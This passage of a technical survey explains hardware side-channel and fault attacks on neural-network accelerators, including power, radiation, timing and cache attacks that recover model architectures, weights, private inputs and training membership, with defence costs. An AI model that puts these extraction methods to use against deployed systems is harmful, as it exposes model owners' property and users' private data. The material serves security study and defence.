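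Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiply-and-add steps, and the check takes about 3n². With n = 4,096, the check adds 0.07% to the arithmetic. The total overhead is higher, because the chip also has to read the matrices again or add them up as they pass through, but it can still be far less than the overhead of computing everything twice. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the check has to ignore small differences and will miss small enough errors.

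This check would expose many of the faults in *DeepStrike* and *Lightning*, which corrupt the products and sums. It would catch the duplicated weights in *Deep-Dup* only if the owner had already computed the weights' checksum from a clean copy. If the chip computes the checksum from the weights it has just received, the sums will agree because both use the same wrong weights. The check would also miss a glitch in the final comparison of scores or a fault in copying the input image, because neither step is part of the multiplication.

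Changes to the model are a weaker defence. Rakin and colleagues found that a network with four times as many weights withstood only somewhat more faults, 21 instead of 14 for ResNet-20 and 84 instead of 63 for VGG-11. Keeping the most sensitive layers on the chip, so that their weights avoid the vulnerable transfer from DRAM, roughly doubled the number of faults the network withstood. Loading the weights in a new random order each time worked better against a black-box attacker, and ResNet-20 was still 53.3% accurate after 180 faults. But Rakin and colleagues cite an estimate that shuffling can make a chip up to nine times less energy-efficient and cut its throughput by a factor of 3.7.

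## What does the computing logic reveal through power, radiation and timing?

An attacker can copy a model or read its inputs by measuring the chip as it runs, without disturbing the computation. The circuits that multiply and add draw more power for some numbers than for others, give off radiation that varies with the power, and on some chips take longer for some inputs. These signals are weak and noisy, but an attacker with access to the device can often repeat the measurement thousands or millions of times.

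### Why power depends on the data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Changing a wire from 0 to 1 charges it, which takes energy from the power supply, while a wire that keeps its value takes almost none. The power that a circuit spends on switching is roughly

P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance of the wires and gates, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the wires that switch in a clock cycle. At a fixed voltage and frequency, only α changes from one moment to the next, and it depends on the numbers the circuit is processing. The changing current also produces a magnetic field, so a probe near the chip can pick up much the same information without touching the circuit.

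To exploit this, the attacker needs a rule that predicts power draw from a number. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) attacked microcontrollers whose data bus returns to all zeros before each instruction, so the power depends on how many 1s the new value contains, a count called the Hamming weight. When a register overwrites an old value with a new one, the power depends on how many bits differ between the two, called the Hamming distance. For instance, going from 127 (01111111) to 128 (10000000) flips all eight bits, although the number rises by one.

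### Reading layers off a trace

A trace is a recording of power or radiation during one run. In simple power analysis, the attacker looks for patterns in one or a few traces to follow the steps of the computation.

Batina and colleagues could count the neurons of a small network on an 8-bit microcontroller because multiplications and activation functions looked different in the trace. They could also identify the activation function by its duration. ReLU took about 6 microseconds and softmax about 814. Sigmoid and tanh both averaged close to 190 microseconds, but their timing varied with the input in different ways. Identifying activation functions by timing works mainly on processors that run the network as ordinary software.

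Layers can be easier to see on a GPU. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recorded the radiation of NVIDIA's Jetson Nano while it ran a network with two convolutional layers. NVIDIA's software launches each layer as a separate GPU program, and the layers were clearly visible in the trace. Within a layer, the signal dropped almost to zero whenever the threads waited for each other.

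Analyzing a single trace can reveal a model's architecture, because larger layers take longer to run and different layer types produce different patterns. It reveals little about individual weights, because their effect on one trace is too small to distinguish from noise.

### Guessing the weights one at a time

Correlation power analysis recovers the weights by combining many traces. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret 8-bit weight by inputs that the attacker knows, and draws more power the more 1s the product contains. For each of the 256 candidate weights, the attacker calculates the product with every input, counts the 1s to predict the power, and compares the predictions with the measurements. The table shows three of the candidates, with invented measurements.

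| Input | Predicted 1s if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 13 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| **Correlation with the measurements** | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.93 | |

For the input 9 and the candidate 7, the product is 63, or 111111 in binary, which has six ones, so the prediction is six. The correlation is 1 if predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Of the three candidates, 7 clearly fits the measurements best.

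Five measurements are far too few in practice, since one of the 253 other candidates could easily match them by chance. The number of traces an attacker needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation one-tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many traces.

More traces don't solve every problem, however. Doubling a number only shifts its bits to the left, so 14 gives exactly the same counts as 7. Attackers can avoid this by predicting the running total instead of the product. A layer adds up its products one after another:

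sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the known input, wⱼ is the weight and sⱼ is the total so far. Once the attacker knows the previous total, only one weight in the formula is unknown. After finding it, the attacker can calculate the new total and move on to the next weight. Finding nine 8-bit weights this way takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing all nine at once would take 2⁷², or almost five billion trillion.

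### Microcontrollers, FPGAs and the Edge TPU

Batina and colleagues combined both kinds of analysis to recover entire small networks, the largest with three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons. They knew the inputs but not the architecture. Their weight experiments each used about 1,000 traces on the 8-bit chip and about twice as many on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3.

In one result, the best candidate for a weight had the wrong bits, but its value was 0.890625 and the true weight was 0.89. That is close enough for a neural network, although a cipher key would have to be exact.

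The attack also works in reverse, recovering a secret input to a known network. The first layer multiplies each input value by many different weights, so one trace contains many measurements of the same unknown number. Twenty or more multiplications were enough to recover it reliably. An attacker could therefore recover private data that a user submits only once, such as a medical record.

These chips are easy targets because they carry out one multiplication at a time. An FPGA can do many in parallel, but some FPGA designs can still be attacked with few measurements. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) successfully attacked a binarized network, in which each weight has only two possible values, with about 200 traces. *Mercury* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) compares other attacks on the weights of FPGA accelerators, which took between 10,000 and 60,000 runs. Researchers had built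 most of the accelerators in this comparison themselves, and such designs tend to be simpler than commercial ones.

Google's Edge TPU is a commercial chip whose internal design is not public. *TPUXtract* (2025), from North Carolina State University, recovered the architecture of networks running on it from electromagnetic traces. For each layer in turn, the attacker runs possible versions on their own device, records a template for each, and keeps the version whose template best matches the victim's trace. The reported accuracy is 99.91%, and the method also works on networks the attacker has never seen. The attack recovers the type and size of each layer but none of the weights, so the attacker still has to train the copy.

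### How far the attacks reach on GPUs

Before *BarraCUDA*, physical attacks on GPUs had recovered only neural network architectures. Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from two embedded NVIDIA boards running variants of EfficientNet, an image classifier. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture and had an identical board to practise on. They had to work out from NVIDIA's compiled software exactly how the GPU forms its running totals, then find where in the trace each total leaks.

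On the Jetson Nano, the attack recovered 16-bit weights from the first two layers, 9,564 parameters in all, using up to 20 million traces that took ten days to collect. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, it recovered 8-bit weights from the first layer with 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most.

The GPU processes the smaller weights in groups of four, which makes them harder to guess. A single instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all four products to the total. The attacker must therefore try 2³² combinations instead of 256 values, unless three of the four inputs are zero. Horvath and colleagues could set inputs to zero in a network with a single layer. Deeper in a network, the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, and they left open whether an attacker could control these well enough.

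They did not extract a whole model. Their analysis needed about six minutes per 16-bit weight, so a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, or about six weeks on a hundred, which a company or government could manage. At the same rate, a small language model with a billion weights would take over 11,000 years on one machine. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody has yet demonstrated a side-channel attack of this kind on a language model running on an edge device.

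The GPU's parallelism protected the weights less than one might expect, because a small GPU can run only a limited number of threads at the same time and the extra ones mostly wait. When Horvath and colleagues had the Orin Nano process 16 images at once, the number of threads rose 14-fold, but 500,000 traces were still enough to recover the weights.

The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor and the Orin Nano eight, while an H100 data-centre GPU has up to 132 and so runs far more work at once. Horvath and colleagues expect their method to extend to such chips but to require more resources, possibly including several probes recording in parallel. They didn't test this. The attacker would also have to get a probe next to a card inside somebody else's server. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised its customers to prevent physical access.

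Architectures are easier to steal from large GPUs. The *BarraCUDA* team showed in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) that radiation and timing together distinguish networks on an embedded board. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a magnetic sensor costing about $3 near the power cable of a full-size graphics card and reconstructed a network's layers from a single query.

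An attacker may not need a sensor if the GPU reports its power and temperature to ordinary users. *Energon* (2025) used these readings to identify the family of a transformer model with over 89% accuracy on average. However, it chose among publicly available models, which is easier than reconstructing a secret design. A cloud provider can block this attack by restricting access to the readings, but the radiation from a chip is much harder to suppress.

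### Measuring from the neighbouring circuit

On a shared FPGA, an attacker's sensor circuit sends a clock signal down a long chain of delay stages and records how many it passes before the next clock tick. When the victim's circuit draws a lot of current, the shared supply voltage dips and the signal passes fewer stages.

*Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) used such sensors to reconstruct handwritten digits that a binarized network was classifying. The best reconstruction had a 79% correlation with the original image on local boards and 72% on Amazon's cloud FPGAs.

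Yan and colleagues tried to recover the architecture of neural networks from the NVDLA accelerator design, running on an FPGA board. They generated 160 random networks with 2 to 16 layers and recorded thousands of sensor traces. They then trained a neural network to translate a trace into a list of layers, much as speech recognition turns sound into words. After this training, the attack needs only one trace.

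On test traces, about 2% of the layers were wrong when the victim processed handwritten digits and 16% when it processed small colour photographs, although the abstract gives an error rate below 1%. In a separate experiment, moving the sensor to another part of the chip raised the error from 14% to between 25% and 51%. Extra training on traces from all these positions lowered it to between 15% and 23%.

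Even these figures may be optimistic. Yan and colleagues describe taking the training and test traces from the same 160 networks, so the error rates don't measure how well the attack works on an unfamiliar architecture. The layers also came from a short list of permitted types and sizes, and a script on the board started the sensor at the same time as the victim's computation.

The beginning of the trace, before most of the arithmetic, was the most informative part. Yan and colleagues suspect the leak occurs while the processor sends the accelerator the settings for each layer. If so, protecting the multipliers wouldn't stop the attack.

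### Time saved on zeros

Many of the numbers in a neural network are zero, partly because ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so a chip can save time and energy by skipping these multiplications. If 600 of 1,000 inputs are zero, a unit that handles one product per clock cycle finishes in 400 cycles instead of 1,000. Anyone who can time the unit then learns how many inputs were zero, and this number depends on the user's data and the weights.

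Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplier built into each core of recent Xeon server processors, leaks information through timing. According to *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), the unit's timing depends on its operands when it is in its lowest power state. An earlier attack called Thor exploited this to reveal the matrices' sparsity, the share of their entries that are zero.

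Some processors also slow down for numbers extremely close to zero, which need special treatment. Gongye, Fei and Wahl (2020) used this delay to recover all the weights of small networks running as ordinary software on a CPU. An accelerator that always takes the same time for a multiplication avoids both leaks but loses the savings from skipping zeros, which are a major selling point of some designs.

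### Time lost waking up

Power gating switches off idle parts of a chip. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that AMX powers down in stages when idle. One multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered. After increasingly long idle periods, it takes about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles (10 microseconds). The delays don't depend on the values in the matrices.

An attacker whose program shares a core with the victim's model can find out whether the model has recently used AMX by timing one matrix multiplication. If it is fast, another program has used the unit recently enough to keep it powered on.

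This is useful against models that do different amounts of work for different inputs. An early-exit model, for example, stops after a few layers if it is already confident of its answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early exit suggests that the input was one of them. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12. Their attack, which didn't need the model's output, correctly identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the other inputs, for an overall accuracy of 81%.

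Kalyanapu and colleagues also attacked a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to one of several subnetworks called experts. The attack identified the chosen expert every time when one expert had 24 layers and the other had at most 16. Accuracy fell to 82% when the experts had 20 and 24 layers, and to 46%, no better than guessing, when they had 22 and 24. The test was modelled on Mixtral, a well-known open model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the attack would work on similar models.

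Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the overhead of several defences.

| Defence | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully awake | 12% | None |
| Keep it in the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Keep it in the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep it in the deepest stage | None | 35% |
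| Reset it whenever the core changes programs, under 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| The same reset, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Resetting the unit looks best for servers that seldom switch between programs. It would stop a co-tenant from seeing the state the victim left it in. The alternative, making the model always do the same amount of work, takes much more computation. If a model normally uses 2 of its 16 experts, running all 16 could make it up to eight times slower.

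The result applies to a matrix unit inside a CPU. Kalyanapu and colleagues argue that any accelerator, including a GPU, could leak in the same way if it powers its units up and down on demand, but they did not test this.

### Computing inside the memory

In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the weights are stored, which avoids moving them. In an analogue version, the inputs arrive as voltages, each memory cell conducts current according to its weight, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. The total current is the result of the calculation, so power consumption depends on the weights and inputs even more directly than in a digital multiplier. Each weight also stays in one place, which makes the power pattern easier to recognise.

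In-memory computing architectures keep a network's weights off the memory bus, so an attacker can't copy them from the bus traffic. But *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) recovered the type, order and size of a network's layers from power traces. The traces were simulated, so they lack much of the noise of a real chip.

### Masking, shuffling and noise

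Masking splits each secret into random parts. To hide the weight 7, a chip can use a random number such as 200 as one part and 7 − 200 as the other. In 8-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 255, 7 − 200 is 63. With the input 5, the chip multiplies each part separately and gets 232 and 59, which add up to 35 after wrapping around, or 5 × 7. Because the chip draws a new random number every time, an attacker can't learn anything about the weight from the power used for either part alone.

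Multiplication and addition are easy to mask, but ReLU is not, because neither part alone shows whether the complete number is negative. The protection in *MaskedNet* made the FPGA design 2.8 times slower and 2.3 times larger. *BoMaNet* (2020), by the same researchers, masked an entire network, which made the circuit only 3.5% slower but 5.9 times larger. No leak from individual parts was found in 2 million traces.

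An attacker can still combine the measurements of both parts in a second-order attack, but this takes many more traces because combining them also multiplies the noise. Masking doesn't hide the architecture either, since a masked layer still has a recognisable beginning, end and length.

Shuffling makes the chip perform the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight it is using at any moment. If a weight can appear in any of 100 positions, its correlation at one fixed position drops to about a hundredth, and the attacker needs roughly 10,000 times as many traces. If the attacker adds up the signal over all 100 positions, the increase is only about 100 times. Kurian and colleagues point out that shuffling also depends on the chip working through the multiplications one by one, which GPUs and TPUs don't do.

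Noise is the least reliable of the three defences. If the random noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many traces, which is rarely an obstacle for someone who owns the device. Noise works better against attacks that rely on a single trace. When Yan and colleagues added noise with a tenth of the signal's power, their attack's error rate rose from 5% to 71%. An attacker who can record the same model many times could average much of that noise away.

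All these defences are hard to add to a chip already on the market. Kurian and colleagues therefore changed the model instead of the hardware. They trained several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and had the Edge TPU pick one at random for each input. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the models ran up to 5.57 times slower. Protecting only the first two layers of an EfficientNet model made it 3.17 times slower.

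They judged the protection by a standard leakage test. It compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs and calculates

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

where μ, σ² and N are the average, the variance and the number of traces in each group. A value above 4.5 counts as a sign of leakage. In a two-layer network with two versions of each layer, the highest value fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first, where the user's input itself affects the signal.

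With eight very different versions, t-values for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, although the peak stayed slightly above, and the first layer still reached 42. That test used 20,000 traces, while the earlier one used 100,000. In the formula, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so 42 would become about 94 with 100,000 traces. Patient attackers collect far more traces than that. *BarraCUDA*, for example, used millions.

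The test also measures leakage in general, and Kurian and colleagues did not try to extract the weights. An attacker could still do so in principle. With eight versions in random rotation, each one is active in about an eighth of the traces, so its weights should be detectable with roughly 64 times as many measurements. An attack that originally took ten days would then need almost two years of recording.

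## How does a shared cache reveal a model's architecture?

An attacker who shares a machine with a model can learn about the model's architecture remotely, by running a program and timing that program's memory reads, whereas measuring a chip's power or radiation usually requires being close to it. The read times depend on which data are in the cache, which depends partly on what other programs have been doing. Researchers first used this technique to steal encryption keys, then applied it to neural networks on CPUs and later on GPUs.

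### Hits and misses

A cache stores data in small blocks called lines. A read that finds its line in the cache is a hit, and one that has to go to the slower DRAM is a miss. A line's address determines which group of slots, called a set, it can go into. When a set is full, a new line pushes out an old one, even if the two lines belong to different users.

Flush+Reload exploits memory that the attacker and the victim share, typically the code of a software library that the operating system stores only once. The attacker removes a line of this code from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A fast read means the victim ran that code in the meantime, which brought the line back into the cache.

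Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The attacker fills a cache set with their own data, waits, and reads the data again. A slow read means another program used an address in the same set and pushed some of the attacker's data out. If the attacker knows which library function uses that set, they can tell when the victim called it without ever seeing the victim's data.

Flush+Reload gives the cleaner signal. Prime+Probe is more practical in the cloud, because most providers have stopped merging identical memory pages from different customers.

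### How a layer becomes a matrix multiplication

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) used both methods against image classifiers running on a CPU. The attack relies on software turning most of a neural network's work into matrix multiplications, whose dimensions follow from the shape of each layer.

Take a convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 3×3 kernels and 128 filters. The input channels are 64 grids of numbers from the previous layer. Each filter looks at a 3×3 patch of all 64 grids at once, so it has 64 × 3 × 3 = 576 weights. The software writes each filter as a row, which makes a matrix of 128 rows and 576 columns. It also writes the 576 input numbers under the filter as a column, one for each position in the image. With 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, the multiplication is

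(128 × 576) times (576 × 3,136) = (128 × 3,136)

The inner dimension, which the two matrices share, is 576. The outer dimension of 128 is the number of filters.

An attacker who learns these dimensions can calculate the kernel's size. If the previous layer had 64 filters, this layer has 64 input channels, and the kernel's width is √(576 / 64) = 3. This assumes a square kernel, since a 1×9 kernel would also give 576, but nearly all modern image networks use square ones.

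### Counting the blocks

Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so the libraries that multiply them work on one block at a time. Each block requires calls to the same few functions, and a cache attack reveals when these calls happen. OpenBLAS is open source, so its maximum block size is public. Yan and colleagues worked out the maximum for Intel's closed-source library, MKL, by enlarging a matrix until the number of blocks went up by one.

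Suppose the library splits the inner dimension into blocks of at most 256. A dimension of 576 needs three blocks. OpenBLAS avoids a very small last block by dividing the remainder equally between the last two, so the blocks are 256, 160 and 160. The attacker counts three iterations and finds that the last one takes 160/256 = 0.625 times as long as a full one. The dimension k is then

k = (i − 2) × Q + 2 × (t_last / t_full) × Q

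where i is the number of iterations, Q is the maximum block size, and t_last and t_full are the times for the last block and a full block. This gives 256 + 2 × 0.625 × 256 = 576.

The library copies the outer dimension in much smaller pieces, which makes it easier to measure. If each piece holds 24 filters, for example, a layer with 128 filters needs six pieces, and an attacker who counts six knows the layer has between 121 and 144 filters. If the designer chose a multiple of 64, as is common, the number must be 128.

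The number of multiplications gives the number of layers. A longer pause between multiplications can reveal a shortcut, which adds an earlier layer's output to a later one, because the addition takes extra time. The attacker can also tell ReLU from sigmoid and tanh, because sigmoid and tanh normally call the standard mathematics library and ReLU doesn't.

### How far the search shrank

The table gives the number of candidate architectures before and after the attack on VGG-16, an older image classifier, and on ResNet-50, a classifier with shortcut connections that skip layers.

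| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the attack** | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| **OpenBLAS, either method** | 16 | 512 |
| **MKL, Flush+Reload** | 64 | 6,144 |
| **MKL, Prime+Probe** | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The number of candidate architectures at the start depends partly on how researchers count them. Yan and colleagues allowed 32 filter counts and 11 kernel widths, or 352 combinations per convolutional layer, and counted only the five distinct kinds of layer in VGG-16. This gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates. In the 2018 version of *Cache Telepathy*, they counted all 16 layers and started from more than 10³⁵ candidates, but the attack still left 16 candidates, so the number left is a better measure of success than the starting number.

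The attacker could never tell from the matrix dimensions whether a model used a pooling layer or a stride, in which the filter moves several pixels at a time. Both shrink the image between two layers and change the dimensions in the same way. Four such ambiguities produce 2⁴ = 16 candidate architectures.

Small matrices were harder to measure. If a dimension is no more than twice the block size, the attacker has no full block to compare with and learns only a range. For one ResNet layer, the measured range was 524 to 1,536 and the true value was 784. Yan and colleagues could often narrow such ranges because consecutive layers must have compatible dimensions. MKL handles small matrices with a different routine, and Prime+Probe's inability to track it accounts for the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates left for ResNet-50.

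The attacker still has to train the remaining candidates to find which one performs like the victim's model. Yan and colleagues assumed two GPU-days per candidate at $3 an hour, and estimated a cost of about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50 on OpenBLAS. Training the 6,144 candidates left by Flush+Reload on MKL would cost over $884,000. These are 2020 prices, and an attacker could save money by abandoning poor candidates early.

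The tests ran on a four-core desktop computer, where the attacker and the victim were two processes under the same operating system and the victim's network used a single thread. A busy cloud server would add noise. The attack also recovers none of the weights. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that weight values usually do not affect which functions run or when.

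Other cache attacks on CPUs differ in how much the attacker must know in advance. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hong and colleagues, presents DeepRecon, which recovers the sequence of layer types and looks for a match among published networks. In GANRED, the attacker instead adjusts their own network until it leaves the same cache trace as the victim's. Liu and colleagues report that this recovered the exact structure of AlexNet and three versions of VGG.

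### Counters and contention on a GPU

The earliest attacks of this kind on GPUs used performance counters, which are built into the hardware and count events such as cache misses or bytes transferred. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. But if two programs compete for the same cache or memory, the counts for one program also reflect what the other is doing.

*Rendered Insecure* (2018), by Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, showed that a spy program on the same GPU could use this effect to recognise websites and extract information about a neural network's structure. *Leaky DNN* (2020) described a similar attack on a time-sliced GPU, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. The attacker ran several programs at once to get more turns on the GPU and so measure the victim more often. A neural network then translated the measurements into a list of layers and their settings, and the attacker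 corrected results that would not make a valid architecture. Liu and colleagues report high accuracy on several families of models.

In February 2019, NVIDIA released a driver update that lets administrators restrict the counters to privileged users. An attacker who can't read them has to use timing instead.

### Spying on the cache of a linked GPU

Large models often need several GPUs, which NVIDIA connects through a fast link called NVLink. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) found in *Spy in the GPU-box* that this link lets a program on one GPU attack the cache of another. They used a DGX-1, a server with eight Tesla P100 GPUs.

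The attack works because when a program on GPU B reads memory that belongs to GPU A, the hardware caches the data in A's L2 cache, not B's. An attacker on B with only ordinary user rights can therefore reserve some memory on A and use Prime+Probe on A's cache across the link. Reads over the link take longer, but the attacker can still clearly tell hits from misses.

Dutta and colleagues recorded which cache sets had misses over time and turned each recording into an image. A classifier trained on these images identified, with 99.91% accuracy, which of six programs the other GPU was running. The programs performed standard computing tasks, such as matrix multiplication and sorting numbers into a histogram.

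The evidence on neural networks is much more limited. Dutta and colleagues attacked a small network with one hidden layer while it trained on handwritten digits. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 hidden neurons to 6,846 with 128, 8,744 with 256 and 10,197 with 512. An attacker could therefore tell these four sizes apart, at least on a machine with no other work. They did not try to recover the structure of a deep network or report how often the attack would guess the size correctly. The number of misses also grows much more slowly than the number of neurons, so sizes closer together would be harder to distinguish.

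### Traffic on the link

The NVLink connection itself also leaks information, because two programs using it at the same time slow each other down. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) introduced the first attack based on these delays. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *NVBleed*, using P100 and V100 GPUs. They found that a 4-byte transfer could delay another program's transfer by more than 10%.

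The attacker repeatedly sends a little data over the link and records how long each transfer takes. Zhang and colleagues used these timings to distinguish 18 programs, including ten neural networks such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They report F1 scores, which combine how many cases the classifier finds with how often its identifications are right. When the victim used two GPUs, timing alone gave 82.7% on the P100 server and 96.8% on Google Cloud's V100 machine. With eight GPUs, the scores were 82.3% and 73.4%, and adding the NVLink performance counters raised them to 90.9% and 85.4%.

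*NVBleed* identifies a network from a known list, as DeepRecon does. Zhang and colleagues left recovering layer settings to future work, so the attack is much less useful than *Cache Telepathy* against a victim who has designed a new architecture.

### Leaks across partitions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether running the victim and the spy in separate virtual machines stops the leak. They rented a machine with four V100 GPUs from Google Cloud and split it into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. The victim rendered one of 50 cartoon characters with the 3D program Blender. The spy read the counters of a link that connected the two pairs of GPUs but carried none of the victim's data. The counters still changed with the victim's traffic elsewhere, and the spy identified the character with an F1 score of 88.6%.

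The leak came from the counters, not from timing, because the two virtual machines could not slow each other down. Restricting the counters in the driver doesn't prevent the leak, since cloud customers can usually install a driver from before the restriction in their own virtual machine.

Zhang and colleagues divided the rented machine themselves, so they did not show that Google places two customers on linked GPUs. They also attacked a rendering program rather than a neural network. They tested the P100 and V100, which date from 2016 and 2017, but not the third generation of NVLink or NVSwitch, the switching chip that connects GPUs in newer servers.

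NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is a stronger barrier, because an attacker in one partition can't push data out of another partition's slice of the L2 cache. But in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues found that MIG did not divide the last-level TLB, a small cache that stores recent translations from a program's memory addresses to physical ones. They used this shared TLB to send data from one partition to another.

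That was a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to communicate secretly. It proves that the partitions are not completely separate, but spying on a victim that isn't cooperating is harder. Such spying would also reveal only which memory pages the victim used, not the exact addresses.

### Why scratchpads lack this channel

TPUs and many edge chips keep their working data in scratchpads, where each piece of data stays until an explicit instruction overwrites it. The program specifies where the data are, so there are no hits or misses, and a second program cannot evict the data just by reading its own memory. Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe therefore have nothing to measure in a scratchpad.

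A scratchpad can still leak information through timing if several requests compete for it. GPUs have scratchpads as well as caches, and their scratchpads are divided into banks, each of which can serve only a limited number of requests at a time. Dutta and colleagues mention an attack that exploited the resulting delays on a GPU running encryption. On a dedicated inference chip with a fixed schedule, such delays are less likely to depend on secret data.

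An accelerator without a cache can still reveal a model's architecture if the weights come from DRAM, because the memory traffic also has a pattern. A scratchpad may also keep one user's data until the next user's program overwrites it.

### Is the architecture still a secret?

Many companies run open-weight models, whose developers publish the number and size of the layers along with the weights. An attacker who knows which of these models a service uses doesn't need a cache attack to learn its architecture. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the networks attacked in *Cache Telepathy*, were also public. Yan and colleagues chose them because they were standard, widely used image networks.

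An attacker may still want to know which public model a service is based on. Companies often fine-tune an open model on their own data, which changes the weights but usually not the architecture. A cache attack can then identify the original model, whose published weights are a good starting point for a white-box attack. The cache attack can't recover the changes from fine-tuning.

Pruning changes the architecture if it removes whole filters or neurons. The new dimensions are valuable to an attacker but harder to measure exactly, because the method in *Cache Telepathy* depends on rounding to conventional sizes. In the example above, a result between 121 and 144 identifies a layer with 128 filters only if the number of filters must be a multiple of 64. If pruning could have left any number, that layer has 24 possible sizes, and ten such layers would have 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, combinations.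 Pruning that only sets individual weights to zero may leave the dimensions unchanged, in which case the attack would not detect the pruning.

Proprietary architectures are the most valuable target, and some evidence suggests that cache attacks work on unfamiliar designs. A Flush+Reload attack on a CPU reconstructed the architecture of ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier designed by automated search, without errors or prior knowledge of its family. But none of these attacks has recovered the architecture of any of the largest proprietary models, which run on many accelerators at once, often on machines that no outside customer shares.

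For smaller private models, learning the architecture can be the first step of a larger attack. An attacker can query the service, collect its answers and train a copy with the same architecture on them. Knowing the architecture also helps with membership inference, which tests whether a particular example was in the training data. For both attacks, a list of a few hundred candidate architectures is far more useful than a list of 10⁴⁶.

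### Partitions, counters and constant patterns

Cache partitioning is the most direct defence because it removes the competition for space. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology can reserve part of every set in a CPU's last-level cache for one program. In a set with 16 slots, two programs could have eight each, and neither could push out the other's lines. Each program then has a smaller cache, so the library has to use smaller blocks to fit. Yan and colleagues expected some loss of speed but considered it acceptable. Switching off shared memory pages has a smaller drawback, but it stops only Flush+Reload.

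A partition protects only the component it divides, and MIG leaves the TLB undivided. It also doesn't protect customers from each other if a provider runs them in turn inside one MIG partition, because they share that partition's slice of the L2 cache. For NVLink, Zhang and colleagues write that current hardware doesn't support the dynamic partitioning that others have proposed for single GPUs.

Restricting performance counters gives only limited protection. When Zhang and colleagues limited the spy to one reading per second, it still identified the Blender character with an F1 score above 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing. Without counters, an attacker who shared the link could estimate the traffic from transfer times and reach over 83%. Timing revealed nothing between virtual machines, so blocking the counters there should stop the attack, provided customers can't undo the block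 by changing the driver. Attackers can get around less precise clocks by building their own timers, and many legitimate programs need accurate timing.

The library can also hide the pattern by changing how it multiplies. In 2018, Yan and colleagues suggested that removing one of OpenBLAS's optimisations would make two of the three dimensions hard to recover, but by 2020 they had concluded that it would make recovery only slightly harder. Telepathic Headache, a defence designed against *Cache Telepathy*, performs parts of the multiplication in a random order, which greatly increases the number of candidates. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop GANRED, which doesn't need to follow the multiplication step by step.

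Code with a constant pattern would go further by making every layer look the same, whatever its real size. The simplest way is to pad small matrices with zeros, but the chip then has to multiply the zeros too. If the largest layer in a network has 512 filters and an inner dimension of 1,152, padding the example layer from 128 × 576 to that size makes it take eight times as many multiplications. A developer can reduce this extra work by padding to a few standard sizes, but that reveals which size each layer uses.

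## Can caches and leftover on-chip data reveal what users and language models write?

A language model's matrix multiplications have much the same pattern whatever the user types, so timing them reveals the model's architecture but not the conversation. Other steps read different memory addresses for different words, and an attacker on the same machine can use these differences to recover a user's prompt or the model's answer. Some GPUs have also left one program's data in on-chip memory, where the next program could read it.

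### One row for each token

Each token a language model knows has a number, called its ID, and a row in the embedding table. Before the first layer, the software reads each token's row to get the list of numbers that represents it. The rows usually lie one after another in memory, so the ID determines the address:

address of the row = start of the table + token ID × size of a row

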